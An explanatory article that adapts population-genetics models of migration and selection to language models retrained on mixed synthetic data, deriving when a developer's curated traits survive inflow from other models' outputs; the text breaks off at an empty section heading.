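# Can One Model's Curated Values Survive When Models Train on Each Other's Data?

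## What does it mean for models to exchange values through training data?

Large language models learn to produce text by training on text. Until a few years ago, people had written nearly all of it, but a growing share now comes from other language models. This includes web pages written with chatbots, answers that one company collected from another company's product, and exercises that a developer generated with its own older model. Researchers call such model-written training data synthetic data. Along with facts and phrasing, it carries habits of behaviour, such as how readily a model agrees with its user or admits that it does not know something. A model that its developer is trying to teach good habits therefore also picks up habits that other developers chose, or that nobody chose. Population genetics, the branch of biology that tracks how common each variant of a gene is, has long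 studied a similar problem, in which natural selection favours a trait in one place while newcomers from elsewhere keep diluting it.

Two developers, A and B, might each run a chatbot. A wants its model to admit uncertainty, so its staff remove confident guesses from the training examples and keep answers that admit when the evidence is thin. After training, 90% of the model's answers to hard questions admit doubt. B has no preference, and its model admits doubt 30% of the time. Users of both chatbots paste answers into forums, help pages and blogs, and a year later both developers scrape those pages for their next models. If a fifth of each new training set comes from this shared pool, and each model wrote half of the pool, then B's model wrote a tenth of the training data for A's next model. If that next model reproduces the mix in its data, and A does no fresh selection, its rate of admitted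 doubt falls from 90% to 84% (nine tenths of 90 plus one tenth of 30). Without any effort by B, its model's rate rises from 30% to 36%.

The developers and numbers are invented, but the arrangement is close to real practice. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) reviewed the published papers on model families such as GPT, Llama and Phi. They found that the scraped datasets overlap heavily, and that developers tend to reuse part of their old data at each update and add fresh text from the web. From this they built a formal workflow in which several developers release models, the models' outputs go into one public pool, and every developer trains its next version on data from the pool and its own private data.

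An *aligned trait* is a tendency in a model's outputs that its developer wants and curates for. Its measure is the share of outputs that show it, which is 90% for A at the start. Calling a trait aligned doesn't imply that the developer wants the right thing. *Curation* is any step that keeps, drops or reweights training examples according to a preference, whether the preference is applied by people, a filter or a reward model (a model that scores outputs). A *generation* is one turn of the retraining loop, in which a model's outputs enter the data its successor trains on. The *inflow share*, written *m*, is the fraction of one generation's training data that comes from outside the curated source. A's curated source includes both its selected examples and the text of the model it trained on them, so *m* in the example is 0.1, even though A took a fifth of its data from the pool.

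### Where another model's text can get in

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. Much of that text comes from web scrapes such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. These scrapes also collect text that chatbots have written and that has ended up on the web.

Fine-tuning follows, using a much smaller set of examples that show the behaviour the developer wants. People or models can write these examples. Vu and colleagues note that Microsoft fine-tuned one of its Phi models on synthetic data made to fill gaps in mathematical reasoning. In preference training, the model produces answers, people or a reward model score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most of the text at this stage has to come from the model being trained, because reinforcement learning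 at scale cannot run on another model's generations, according to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research. But another model can supply the scores, so its preferences can influence training through curation.

### Scraped web text

A developer can decline to copy a competitor's model and still train on its outputs, because those outputs appear on web pages. In the supplement to its 2025 *Nature* paper, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek states that it pretrained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, only on web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. But it also states that "some web pages contain a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and that the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's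 researchers told the paper's referees they had not trained their reasoning model, R1, on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by the end of that period. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

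Other counts differ considerably. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, and on over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. Pew and Visokay and colleagues both drew on Common Crawl and used the detector Open Pangram, so much of the gap between their figures probably comes from method. Pew reported the share of pages that Open Pangram flagged, while Visokay and colleagues combined two detectors and corrected for pages that each misses or wrongly flags. The marketing firm Graphite counted only new articles and listicles, and found that about half of them had been written mainly by models since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

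These percentages count pages. They are not inflow shares, because developers filter pages and weight some sources above others. AI text is also least common on the sites that other sites link to most. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it makes up 11.6% of pages on the most central domains and 27.5% on the least central, so a developer who favours well-known sources would take in less AI text than the average suggests. The counts also don't identify whose model wrote the AI text, so they can't be used to distinguish A's returning text from B's.

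### Distillation

A developer can also collect another model's outputs on purpose and train on them, which people in the field call distillation. The term originally meant only training a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to a model do not expose this full set of probabilities, as Interconnects explains, so outsiders train the student to predict the teacher's answers instead.

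The largest case on record is Anthropic's allegation, made in February 2026, that three Chinese developers generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Interconnects estimates that the MiniMax and Moonshot exchanges would total 150 to 400 billion tokens if each ran to between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens. By comparison, the fine-tuning set of the open model Olmo 3 held 20 billion. It is unknown how much of the Claude data went into a finished model.

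Most of the alleged copying targeted skills such as coding and using software tools, which seem far from values, but two of Anthropic's allegations are closer. It alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, in effect using it as a reward model, and had it write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive queries. Grading is a form of curation, so a developer who uses another company's model to grade answers adopts some of that company's judgement about what a good answer is, even if the developer keeps none of the text the model wrote.

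### A developer's own models

In-house reuse is the best documented route, because developers have less reason to hide it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic data for their successor. OpenAI says it also used specialised internal models and unnamed third-party ones, for purposes including instruction following, reasoning and safety. The use of third-party models makes this partly distillation as well. Anthropic lists users' conversations, including Claude's replies, among its training sources when the user has opted in or sent feedback, or when the company has flagged the exchange for breaking its rules.

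Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, built R1 by first fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand worked examples. Some of these were outputs of an earlier model, R1-Zero, which human annotators had tidied up. After a round of reinforcement learning, they used rejection sampling, in which the model writes many answers and the developer keeps those that pass a check. They then fine-tuned on data that included the kept answers, and ran a last round of reinforcement learning aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, a medical study that summarises the process, puts the synthesised data at about 800,000 samples. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, cites documented pipelines in which over 98% of the data for alignment training was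 synthetic.

Text from a developer's own model is not strictly inflow, but it passes on whatever the older model took in from outside. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into several smaller models, so a phrase or habit could in principle have travelled from an OpenAI model to a web page, then into DeepSeek's base model, R1-Zero, R1 and finally the smaller models. Only the last few of these five steps involved anyone at DeepSeek choosing a model's output as training material.

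### What developers do not disclose

Working out *m* for a real model requires knowing what fraction of its data other models wrote, which models those were, and what the developer filtered out. Developers publish almost none of this. Vu and colleagues could trace datasets by name only in papers up to 2023; later papers describe their data as "publicly available" and give little other detail. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI companies, found them most opaque about training data, computing power and what happens to their models after release.

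The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form, and the authorities have been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The form covers synthetic data, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the level of detail varies by source to protect trade secrets. Maynard observes in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that providers declare whether they used a kind of source, but not how much of it. The GPT-6 Astra summary, which is typical, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, some from Common Crawl and some from models, but doesn't give the proportions.

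The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, finds and grades these summaries. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries that the group found and 46 models for which it thinks a summary is due but missing. The summary for GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. In August, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) noted that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls, that most cite Common Crawl without giving the version, and that the wording on synthetic data is often unclear. The version matters because a crawl from 2021 contains almost no AI text and one from 2026 contains a great deal. Any figure for a leading model's inflow share is therefore a guess at present, and only the model's developer could measure it.

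### The vocabulary of population genetics

Suppose grass is growing on the waste heap of an old mine, where metals in the soil poison most plants, and one version of a gene lets the grass tolerate the metal. Biologists call the different versions of a gene *alleles*. The *allele frequency* of the tolerant version is its share of all copies of that gene in the population. If 90 of every 100 copies are the tolerant version, its frequency is 0.9.

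*Fitness* is the average number of offspring that carriers of an allele leave, compared with carriers of the alternative. *Selection* is the change in allele frequency caused by a difference in fitness. Its usual measure is the selection coefficient *s*, the proportional disadvantage of the less fit type. For example, if plants without the tolerant allele leave nine seedlings for every ten that tolerant plants leave, *s* is 0.1.

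*Migration*, or gene flow, is the arrival of alleles from another population. Here the wind carries in pollen from the pasture next door, where tolerance is useless and rare. The migration rate *m* is the fraction of gene copies in each generation that have just arrived from outside.

*Drift* is change by chance alone. It happens because each generation is a finite sample of the one before, and no sample is perfectly representative. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proved that the same process occurs in the simplest possible language model, which draws each word independently and relearns its word frequencies from its own output. On average, a word's frequency stays the same. But a word with frequency *p* is absent from a batch of *M* words with probability (1 − *p*)^*M*, so a word that makes up one in ten thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch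 of ten thousand. If the model learns from that batch alone, it loses the word permanently, even though nothing selected against it.

Each of these terms has a proposed counterpart in the training of models.

| Genetics | Proposed counterpart in training | In the case of developer A |
|---|---|---|
| Allele | One version of a behaviour | An answer that admits doubt, or a confident guess |
| Allele frequency | Share of outputs that show the trait | 90% at the start |
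| Fitness | An output's chance of entering the next training set, or its weight there | Higher for answers that admit doubt |
| Selection (*s*) | Curation, with its strength | A's staff discard some of the confident guesses |
| Migration (*m*) | Inflow of outside text | The tenth that B's model wrote |
| Drift | Random change from learning on a finite sample | A rare way of hedging happens to be missing from the data |

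Gilestro has drawn up the most complete dictionary of this kind and grades each entry by its support. An exact derivation and measurements on trained networks both support the entry for drift. Gilestro marks other entries, mostly about merging the weights of several models, as hypotheses for language models at full scale. In the entry for migration, the immigrants are verified real data, which rescue a line of models from decay, whereas the immigrants in A's case are another model's outputs, which erode A's curated values. The same arithmetic can describe both cases, but evidence that immigration helps in Gilestro's setting does not show that it would help A.

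To add selection to the example, suppose A screens the mixed data with a filter that keeps every answer that admits doubt and 90% of those that don't, so that *s* is 0.1. The rate rises from 84% to about 85%. The inflow had lowered it by six points in that generation, and the filter restored little more than one. Whether the trait settles at a lower level over many generations or disappears depends on how *s* compares with *m*, and geneticists have a formula for this.

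Applying the formula to language models assumes that the pairings in the table hold, a hypothesis that needs testing. The example assumed that a model reproduces a behaviour as often as it appears in the training data. When Gilestro repeatedly retrained small networks, they did not reproduce their data so precisely. Some shifted probability to items absent from their training data, and others to the most common items. If the hypothesis is right, a model trained on a mixture of known proportions should show the trait at close to the rate the formula gives, and so should each later generation.

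## When does selection keep a local trait despite immigration?

By about 1930, geneticists had described how a population can settle at a balance between local selection and immigration. Sibly and Curnow (2023) credit this to J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright, two founders of population genetics. In the simplest version, the continent-island model, migrants move from a large continent to a small island every generation and none move back, so the continent never changes. Selection on the island favours one version of a gene, the local allele, and every immigrant carries the other.

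The arithmetic is easiest for organisms that have one copy of each gene, as bacteria do. Let *p* be the frequency of the local allele on the island. Its carriers have fitness 1 and everyone else has fitness 1 − *s*, so the average fitness is *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*), or more simply 1 − *s*(1 − *p*). Selection changes the allele's frequency to *p* divided by that average. Immigrants then replace a share *m* of the population, and since none of them carries the allele, this multiplies its frequency by 1 − *m*. The frequency in the next generation, *p*′, is therefore:

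*p*′ = (1 − *m*)*p* / (1 − *s*(1 − *p*))

The frequency stops changing when *p*′ = *p*, or equivalently when *s*(1 − *p*) = *m*, so the equilibrium frequency is 1 − *m*/*s*. This is above zero only if *m* is smaller than *s*. *The effects of linkage and gene flow on local adaptation* (Bürger and Akerman, 2011) traces this condition to Haldane's work of 1930.

Suppose *s* is 0.2. If immigrants make up 5% of each generation, 75% of the islanders have the local trait at equilibrium. At 19% immigration, only 5% have it. At 25%, the trait declines toward zero, which biologists call swamping. If everyone on the island starts with the trait, its frequency drops to 75% in the first generation and then falls more slowly. Once the trait is rare, its frequency is multiplied by 0.75/0.8, or 0.9375, each generation, so it halves about every eleven generations.

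In this version of the model the trait fades gradually as *m* approaches *s*, because selection helps it most when it is rare. Carriers of a rare allele compete almost entirely with less fit neighbours and gain nearly the full advantage *s*, but once the allele is common they compete mostly with each other and gain little. If bad luck or a burst of immigration pushes the trait below its equilibrium, it recovers unless it has been lost entirely. The equilibrium depends only on the current values of *m* and *s*, whatever the island's history.

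Complete loss also requires that no immigrant carries the local allele, because carriers would keep reintroducing it (*A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics*, 2013). In the example of the two chatbots, B's model admits doubt 30% of the time, so B's text could pull A's rate down towards 30% but not below it. A habit is most at risk of being lost completely if only A's model has it.

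The grass on the mine waste is an extreme case, because selection on most traits is much weaker. LibreTexts' *The Interaction of Selection, Mutation, and Migration*, a textbook chapter, describes sweet vernal grass at the Trelogan Mine in North Wales, where alleles for zinc intolerance are nearly absent from the waste heap even though seed and pollen must cross from the meadow beside it. Since intolerant plants can't grow there, *s* is close to 1, and almost any realistic amount of immigration is too small to swamp the tolerant type.

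### When loss is abrupt

Most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene. A *recessive* allele affects the organism only if both copies are of that type. If the local allele is recessive and rare, nearly every copy of it is paired with a continental allele and gives the organism no benefit. Selection therefore favors the local allele least when the allele is rare and most at risk of being lost.

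With random mating, a local copy has probability *p* of being paired with another local copy. If selection is weak, this reduces its average advantage over the rest of the population from about *s*(1 − *p*) to about *s* × *p*(1 − *p*). For the allele's frequency to hold steady, this advantage must equal *m*. Since *p*(1 − *p*) is at most one quarter, when *p* is one half, the highest immigration rate the allele can withstand is about *s*/4. At that rate, half of the island's gene copies are still local, but if *m* rises any further, the equilibrium frequency jumps from one half to zero.

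The table compares the two cases for *s* = 0.2, using the exact equations, which give a recessive limit of 0.056 rather than 0.05. The percentages are shares of gene copies. If the allele is recessive, a smaller share of organisms show the trait. For example, when the allele's frequency is 75%, 56% of organisms show it.

| Immigration *m* | One gene copy: settles at | Recessive: settles at, if common to begin with | Recessive: disappears if it starts below |
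|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95% | 95% | 4% |
| 0.04 | 80% | 75% | 21% |
| 0.05 | 75% | 64% | 31% |
| 0.06 | 70% | 0% | any frequency |

The last column shows why lowering *m* afterwards may not bring the trait back. Suppose immigration rises from 0.04 to 0.06 and stays there until the allele's frequency has fallen to 10%. Lowering it back to 0.04 would not save the allele, which needs a frequency of at least 21% to recover at that rate. Immigration would have to fall to around 0.02. If the frequency had dropped to 3%, even 0.01 would be too high. At any *m* above zero, a fully recessive allele disappears if its frequency falls low enough.

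A small increase in *m* can cause the trait to be lost, but the loss may take a long time. At *m* = 0.06, an allele at a frequency near 47% loses less than half a percent of that frequency per generation, so someone who checked the island over a few generations would probably conclude that the trait was stable.

The allele doesn't have to be fully recessive for this to happen. According to a theorem in *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics*, the jump appears at low migration rates when organisms with a single local copy get less than about a third of the full benefit. In one of the survey's examples, organisms with two local copies have fitness 1.1, those with one have 0.91 and those with none have 0.9. At these values, the allele collapses when *m* passes about 0.05, but once rare it can recover only if *m* falls to about 0.011.

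Language models have no paired gene copies, so recessiveness can't apply to them, but selection could still weaken as the trait becomes rare. For example, a developer might train its filter on the model's own good answers. If those became too scarce for the filter to learn from, curation would get worse just as data from other models was displacing the trait, and the developer could face the same kind of trap.

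### Small populations

The formulas so far treat the island as infinitely large. On a real island, drift can also eliminate the trait, most easily when it is already scarce. In the earlier case with *s* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.19, 5% of islanders have the trait, so an island of 100 has five carriers on average. If the next generation is drawn at random, the chance that it includes no carriers is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. Over several hundred generations such a loss becomes likely, and it is permanent because no immigrant can restore the allele. Riis's language model loses rare words by the same process. With *m* at 0.05 and the trait at 75%, the chance of loss is small enough to ignore.

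Finite populations therefore lose traits at immigration rates where the simple formula predicts the traits would persist. Citing Yeaman and Otto (2011), Barton (2024) notes in *Limits to species’ range* that loss becomes likely as migration approaches the threshold, even when selection is quite strong compared with drift.

Drift also makes it hard for a new trait to become established. Suppose a single copy of the favoured allele appears on a large island, and each copy leaves a Poisson-distributed number of descendants, as is usually assumed. With *s* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.05, the new copy has about a 30% chance of founding a lasting lineage. With *m* = 0.19, the chance is about 2.5%. Both migration rates are below the threshold, but at the higher one a trait that has died out would probably have to reappear dozens of times before it became established.

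*Migration Thresholds Govern Allele Collapse Under Repeated Gene Flooding* describes computer simulations of this kind of loss. The simulations varied the migrants' share of the breeding population and the size of their mating disadvantage, with 50 runs for each combination. When migrants made up less than roughly 10 to 15% of breeders, the two resident alleles usually persisted. Above 15 to 20%, both had almost always disappeared by generation 100. The estimated tipping point was a migrant share of 14.5%, give or take 3.8 percentage points, and it changed little with the mating disadvantage.

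The 14.5% figure depends on the strength of selection in the simulations and on counting losses at generation 100, so it is not a general limit. A longer run would give slow losses time to finish. A sharp rise in the chance of loss does not prove that there is a trap like the recessive one. A finite population that follows the smooth formula can also show a sharp rise, because its few remaining carriers die out by chance as *m* nears *s*.

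### Traits built from many genes

Many traits depend on dozens or hundreds of genes, each with a small effect. Selection can keep such a trait even when *m* is not smaller than *s* for each gene, because immigrants bring their unfavourable alleles as a set, and selection can remove many of them together when it removes one migrant. If selection acted on each gene separately, immigration of 1% should be enough to swamp a gene with an advantage of only 0.01.

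Bürger and Akerman calculated how much immigration local alleles of two genes can withstand together. How well the genes protect each other depends on recombination, which reshuffles parents' genes and breaks up inherited combinations. Suppose the local alleles have advantages of 0.05 and 0.2. If recombination separates them so fast that selection acts on each independently, an immigration rate of 0.05 eliminates the weaker one. If they are so close together on a chromosome that they never separate, they act as a single gene with an advantage of 0.25, and both persist up to an immigration rate of 0.25. At a recombination rate of 0.15, the limit for keeping both is 0.1 by their formula, twice what the weaker allele could withstand alone.

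They also found a trap that does not depend on recessiveness. It arises just below the highest immigration rate that two genes of similar effect can withstand, if the recombination rate is close to the strength of selection. An island keeps the favourable combination if it is already common there, but if it is rare, recombination breaks it up faster than selection can spread it. This happens only in a narrow range of immigration rates, from *m* = 0.2 to *m* = 0.225 if both genes' advantages and the recombination rate are 0.2.

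With many genes the effect can be large, even if the genes are not close together. Suppose an immigrant carries *L* unfavourable alleles, each of which lowers fitness by a small fraction *s*. Its fitness relative to a local is about *e*^(−*Ls*). If it breeds, its mate will almost certainly be a local, so its offspring inherit half of those alleles and have fitness *e*^(−*Ls*/2). The grandchildren inherit a quarter, and so on. Multiplying the fitnesses of all these generations gives *e*^(−2*Ls*), which is roughly the fraction of the immigrant's genetic contribution that survives. Multiplying this fraction by *m* gives the *effective inflow*, the part of the inflow that gets past a barrier, which biologists call the effective migration rate. For 200 genes with *s* = 0.01, the effective inflow is less than 2% of the actual inflow.

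The protection depends on the islanders staying different from the immigrants. As continental alleles accumulate on the island, newcomers are at less of a disadvantage there, so more of their genes get through and the difference shrinks further. In the example with 200 genes, the island can withstand immigration of about 0.05, five times the limit for a single gene. At that point about a quarter of its alleles are continental. With slightly more immigration, this feedback continues until all 200 local alleles are gone. Immigrants then have no disadvantage, and a local allele that came back would have only its own advantage of 0.01. Immigration would have to drop below 0.01 before the old traits could spread again. Drift weakens the protection on small islands, because some continental alleles become established there by chance and newcomers are then less different from the islanders.

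These results assume that the local environment always favours the same version of each gene. But selection often favours an intermediate value of a trait, such as a certain height or beak length, and then there is no sharp threshold. In Barton's formula for this case, the average islander ends up between the local ideal and the continental average. The position depends on *m* and on the trait's genetic variance divided by a number that is larger when selection is weaker. This ratio measures how effectively selection pulls the average back. If the ratio and *m* are both 0.05, the average lies halfway between the continental value and the local ideal. If *m* triples to 0.15, the average still lies a quarter of the way from the continental value to the local ideal. Many small shifts in the frequencies of different genes are enough to hold it there, even if immigration would swamp any one of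 those genes on its own.

Whether a threshold matters for A therefore depends partly on the kind of trait it is meant to keep. A model either adds a particular warning to an answer or leaves it out, which resembles having or lacking an allele. The confidence it expresses varies by degree, and might drift towards the outside average without ever disappearing.

### Migration load

Immigration can lower a population's average fitness even when the local trait persists. This reduction, caused by the arrival of poorly adapted alleles, is called *migration load*. In the one-copy model, average fitness is 1 − *s*(1 − *p*). At equilibrium *s*(1 − *p*) equals *m*, so average fitness is 1 − *m* and the load is *m*, whatever the value of *s*.

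Stronger selection doesn't reduce the load. With *m* at 0.05 and *s* at 0.2, a quarter of the islanders lack the local trait, and each of them loses 20% of its fitness. With *s* at 0.06, five sixths lack it and each loses 6%. The average loss is 5% in both cases. Likewise, a stricter filter for A would leave more answers with the trait, but it would still discard a share *m* of the text in each generation if none of the outside text had the trait.

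For organisms with two gene copies, Barton puts the load at 2*m* per gene. If immigrants disrupt *n* independent genes, average fitness is multiplied by *e*^(−2*nm*). With 20 such genes and an *m* of 0.01, the population loses about a third of its fitness, and it survives only if it could otherwise grow fast enough to make up the difference. Linkage also reduces the load. Bürger and Akerman found that two completely linked genes cause about half the load of two independent ones when migration is weak.

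Bolnick and Nosil (2007), in *Natural Selection in Populations Subject to a Migration Load*, studied *Timema cristinae*, a stick insect that lives on two species of plant. Each plant hides a different colour pattern from predators. Among 25 wild populations, those receiving more immigrants contained more insects with the wrong pattern for their plant. As their model had predicted, selection also changed the mix of patterns more within each generation in those populations, because predators had more badly hidden insects to remove. Visibly strong selection can therefore occur alongside high immigration, and it doesn't prove that a population is well adapted.

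### The water snakes of Lake Erie

Testing the theory properly requires estimates of both *m* and *s* for the same trait, and few traits have both. One of the best-known cases is a water snake that lives on islands in western Lake Erie and the surrounding mainland. Mainland snakes have dark bands that hide them among marsh plants. Many island snakes are plain grey and match the bare limestone shores.

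*Microevolution in Island Water Snakes* (King and Lawson, 1997) estimates *s* from an experiment in which researchers marked and released 317 newborn snakes on the islands and recaptured 54 over the following spring and summer. Banded snakes survived at 78 to 90% of the rate of snakes with reduced banding, so *s* was between 0.10 and 0.22. The researchers found no consistent selection among older snakes, probably because they had grown too big for most birds to eat.

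King and Lawson (1995) estimated *m* in *Color-Pattern Variation in Lake-Erie Water Snakes* by comparing proteins that selection doesn't seem to affect. They inferred from the differences between sites that about 13 mainland snakes joined the island population per generation. The islands had about 1,260 adult snakes at the time, which makes *m* about 0.01. But snake numbers had fallen during the twentieth century. If there were once about 16,000, as the length of the shoreline suggests, *m* was only 0.0008.

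Immigration was thus between 10 and 275 times weaker than selection, and the simple formula gives the island allele an equilibrium frequency of at least 90%. Crosses between island and mainland snakes suggested that the reduced pattern is recessive, which makes the true margin smaller. King and Lawson therefore ran a recessive version of the continent-island model for 1,000 generations, roughly the time since rising water cut the islands off. Their lowest estimate of the reduced-pattern allele's final frequency on any island was above 50%.

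The allele did so only if its frequency started at 0.5% or higher. New mutations alone would not make an allele that common, so King and Lawson suggested that chance, perhaps in a small founding population, had first raised its frequency. A starting frequency of 0.5% is enough only at the favourable end of their estimates. With *s* at 0.10 and *m* at 0.01, the equations for a recessive allele require about 10%.

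King and Lawson also ran a version in which many genes control the pattern. It correctly predicted fewer blotches on the islands than on the mainland, but greatly overestimated the difference. They thought that selection or gene flow might have varied over the centuries, or that selection on colour was more complicated than they had assumed. The theory predicts the right direction and shows that the measured forces could have produced the grey snakes. But this is a weak test of the formula's numbers, because a prediction of "above 50%" is easy to satisfy and the uncertainty in *m* spans more than a factor of ten.

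The balance on the islands may also be changing. In *The temporal and spatial scale of microevolution*, Ray and King (2006) found that the mix of colour patterns was fairly steady between 1980 and 2003 but differed markedly from samples taken before 1961. They suggested changes in predators, in the snakes' surroundings or in gene flow as possible reasons. King had warned in 1987 that if the island population kept shrinking, gene flow would overwhelm selection for unbanded snakes. COSEWIC, the committee that assesses endangered wildlife in Canada, repeated this prediction. It could happen without any increase in migration, because the same dozen or so migrants would make up a larger share of a smaller population.

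## What is the threshold for a model retrained on curated and outside data?

Like the island, a retraining loop can contain both a preference that favours some outputs and a fixed outside source that dilutes them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses such a loop mathematically. In each generation, the current model writes *K* candidate outputs and a curator picks one. Every output has a reward, a number for how much curators like it, and the chance of picking a candidate is proportional to *e* raised to its reward. When choosing between two candidates whose rewards differ by 1, the curator picks the better one 73% of the time. If the rewards differ by 0.1, this falls to 52%.

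The next model learns from a mix of many such picks and reference data that stay the same in every generation. The picks have weight λ relative to the reference data, so the reference data make up 1/(1 + λ) of the mix. Picks like these already serve as training data. For example, the image generator Midjourney shows four images for each request, and the JourneyDB dataset collects the ones that users chose to enlarge.

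Without reference data, curation eventually eliminates all but the highest-reward outputs. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of *e*^reward rises in every generation by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The average approaches the highest value that the first model could produce, and the variance falls to zero. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs have a trait that raises the reward by 1, and *K* is very large. After five generations, 94% of outputs have the trait. The procedure never shows the model a reward or a rejected output, but with very large *K* it has the same effect as ordinary preference training in which the penalty for departing from the original model shrinks with each generation.

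An experiment illustrated this with an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each generation the model produced 50,000 images and the curation step kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the image showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten generations. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class at all, the class proportions still became very unequal, because its confidence is higher for some classes than others.

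Mixing in reference data prevents the collapse. If the loop starts from the reference distribution, the average of *e*^reward stays above its starting level, and if the reference share is above 1 − 1/*K*, the model can't move more than a fixed distance from that distribution. In the CIFAR-10 test of classifier confidence, a mix with two thirds real images kept the classes roughly equal while the reward rose and then levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues count staying close to the reference data as a benefit, since theirs are real data or the original model's own outputs. If a developer's reference data are other companies' model outputs, staying close to them works against the curated trait.

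### Two kinds of output

The equations in Ferbach and colleagues' paper determine when a trait missing from the reference data would disappear, though the paper doesn't work this out. Suppose every output either has the trait or lacks it, and having it raises the reward by Δ, the reward gap. Let *p* be the share of the model's outputs that have the trait. The reference share 1/(1 + λ) is the inflow share *m*.

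When *K* is very large, the trait's share among the picks is *p**e*^Δ / (*p**e*^Δ + 1 − *p*). Dividing top and bottom by *e*^Δ, and writing *s* for 1 − *e*^(−Δ), turns this into *p* / (1 − *s*(1 − *p*)). Mixing then multiplies it by 1 − *m*, so the next model's share is:

*p*′ = (1 − *m*)*p* / (1 − *s*(1 − *p*))

This is the continent-island equation for organisms with one copy of each gene. The trait therefore settles at *p*\* = 1 − *m*/(1 − *e*^(−Δ)), and it disappears if *m* reaches 1 − *e*^(−Δ). This threshold is 0.63 for Δ = 1 and 0.095 for Δ = 0.1. For smaller gaps, it is nearly equal to Δ.

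Curation is weaker with only two candidates. Both have the trait with probability *p*², and exactly one has it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), in which case the curator picks it with probability *e*^Δ/(*e*^Δ + 1). The trait's share among the picks is therefore *p*(1 + *t*(1 − *p*)), where *t* is tanh(Δ/2), or (*e*^Δ − 1)/(*e*^Δ + 1). After mixing, the trait's share settles at 1 − *m*/((1 − *m*)*t*), and the threshold is *t*/(1 + *t*). The threshold is 0.32 for Δ = 1 and 0.048 for Δ = 0.1, exactly half the values for very large *K*.

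All of these thresholds can be derived more quickly. When a trait is rare, curation multiplies its share by a factor *G* in each generation, and inflow multiplies it by 1 − *m*. The trait can persist only if the product is above 1, which means *m* must be below 1 − 1/*G*. For Δ = 1, *G* is 2.72 with very many candidates and 1.46 with two. For any number of candidates *K*, the threshold is (1 − 1/*K*)(1 − *e*^(−Δ)).

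| Reward gap Δ | Chance of picking the better of two | Threshold, *K* = 2 | Threshold, *K* = 4 | Threshold, very large *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.048 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

A stronger preference can't make up for having few candidates to choose from. Picking one of *K* candidates can multiply a rare trait's share by at most *K*, so even a curator who compares pairs without error loses the trait once half the data come from outside. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that above the same limit, *m* = 1 − 1/*K*, the loop has only one end state, whatever model it started from. If the outside data lack the trait, a model without the trait is a possible end state, so above that limit it is the only one.

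Below the threshold, the number of candidates still affects how common the trait is. With Δ = 1 and *m* = 0.2, 68% of outputs have the trait when *K* is very large, and 46% have it when *K* is 2. For both values of *K*, the trait becomes less common gradually as *m* rises, rather than disappearing suddenly as it does in the recessive case.

### Curating before or after mixing

In this loop, the outside data aren't curated. A developer could instead mix the data first and have the curators pick from the whole mixture, as A's filter did in the example of the two chatbots. The threshold would be the same, because a rare trait's growth is the product of the same two factors in either order.

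Curating after mixing does raise the level of the trait that users see. With *m* = 0.3, Δ = 1 and very large *K*, the trait makes up 53% of the mixed data at equilibrium in either order. If the model trains directly on the mixed data, it shows the trait 53% of the time when deployed. If curation comes between mixing and training, the model learns from data with a 75% share of the trait. The next inflow of outside data brings that share back down to 53% (0.7 × 75%), and the cycle repeats.

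So a developer who measures its model just after a final round of curation will get a figure that makes the loop look healthier than it is. With pairwise comparisons and the same *m* and Δ, curating last raises the trait only from 7% to 10%, because *m* is already close to the threshold of 0.32.

### Outside data that already contain the trait

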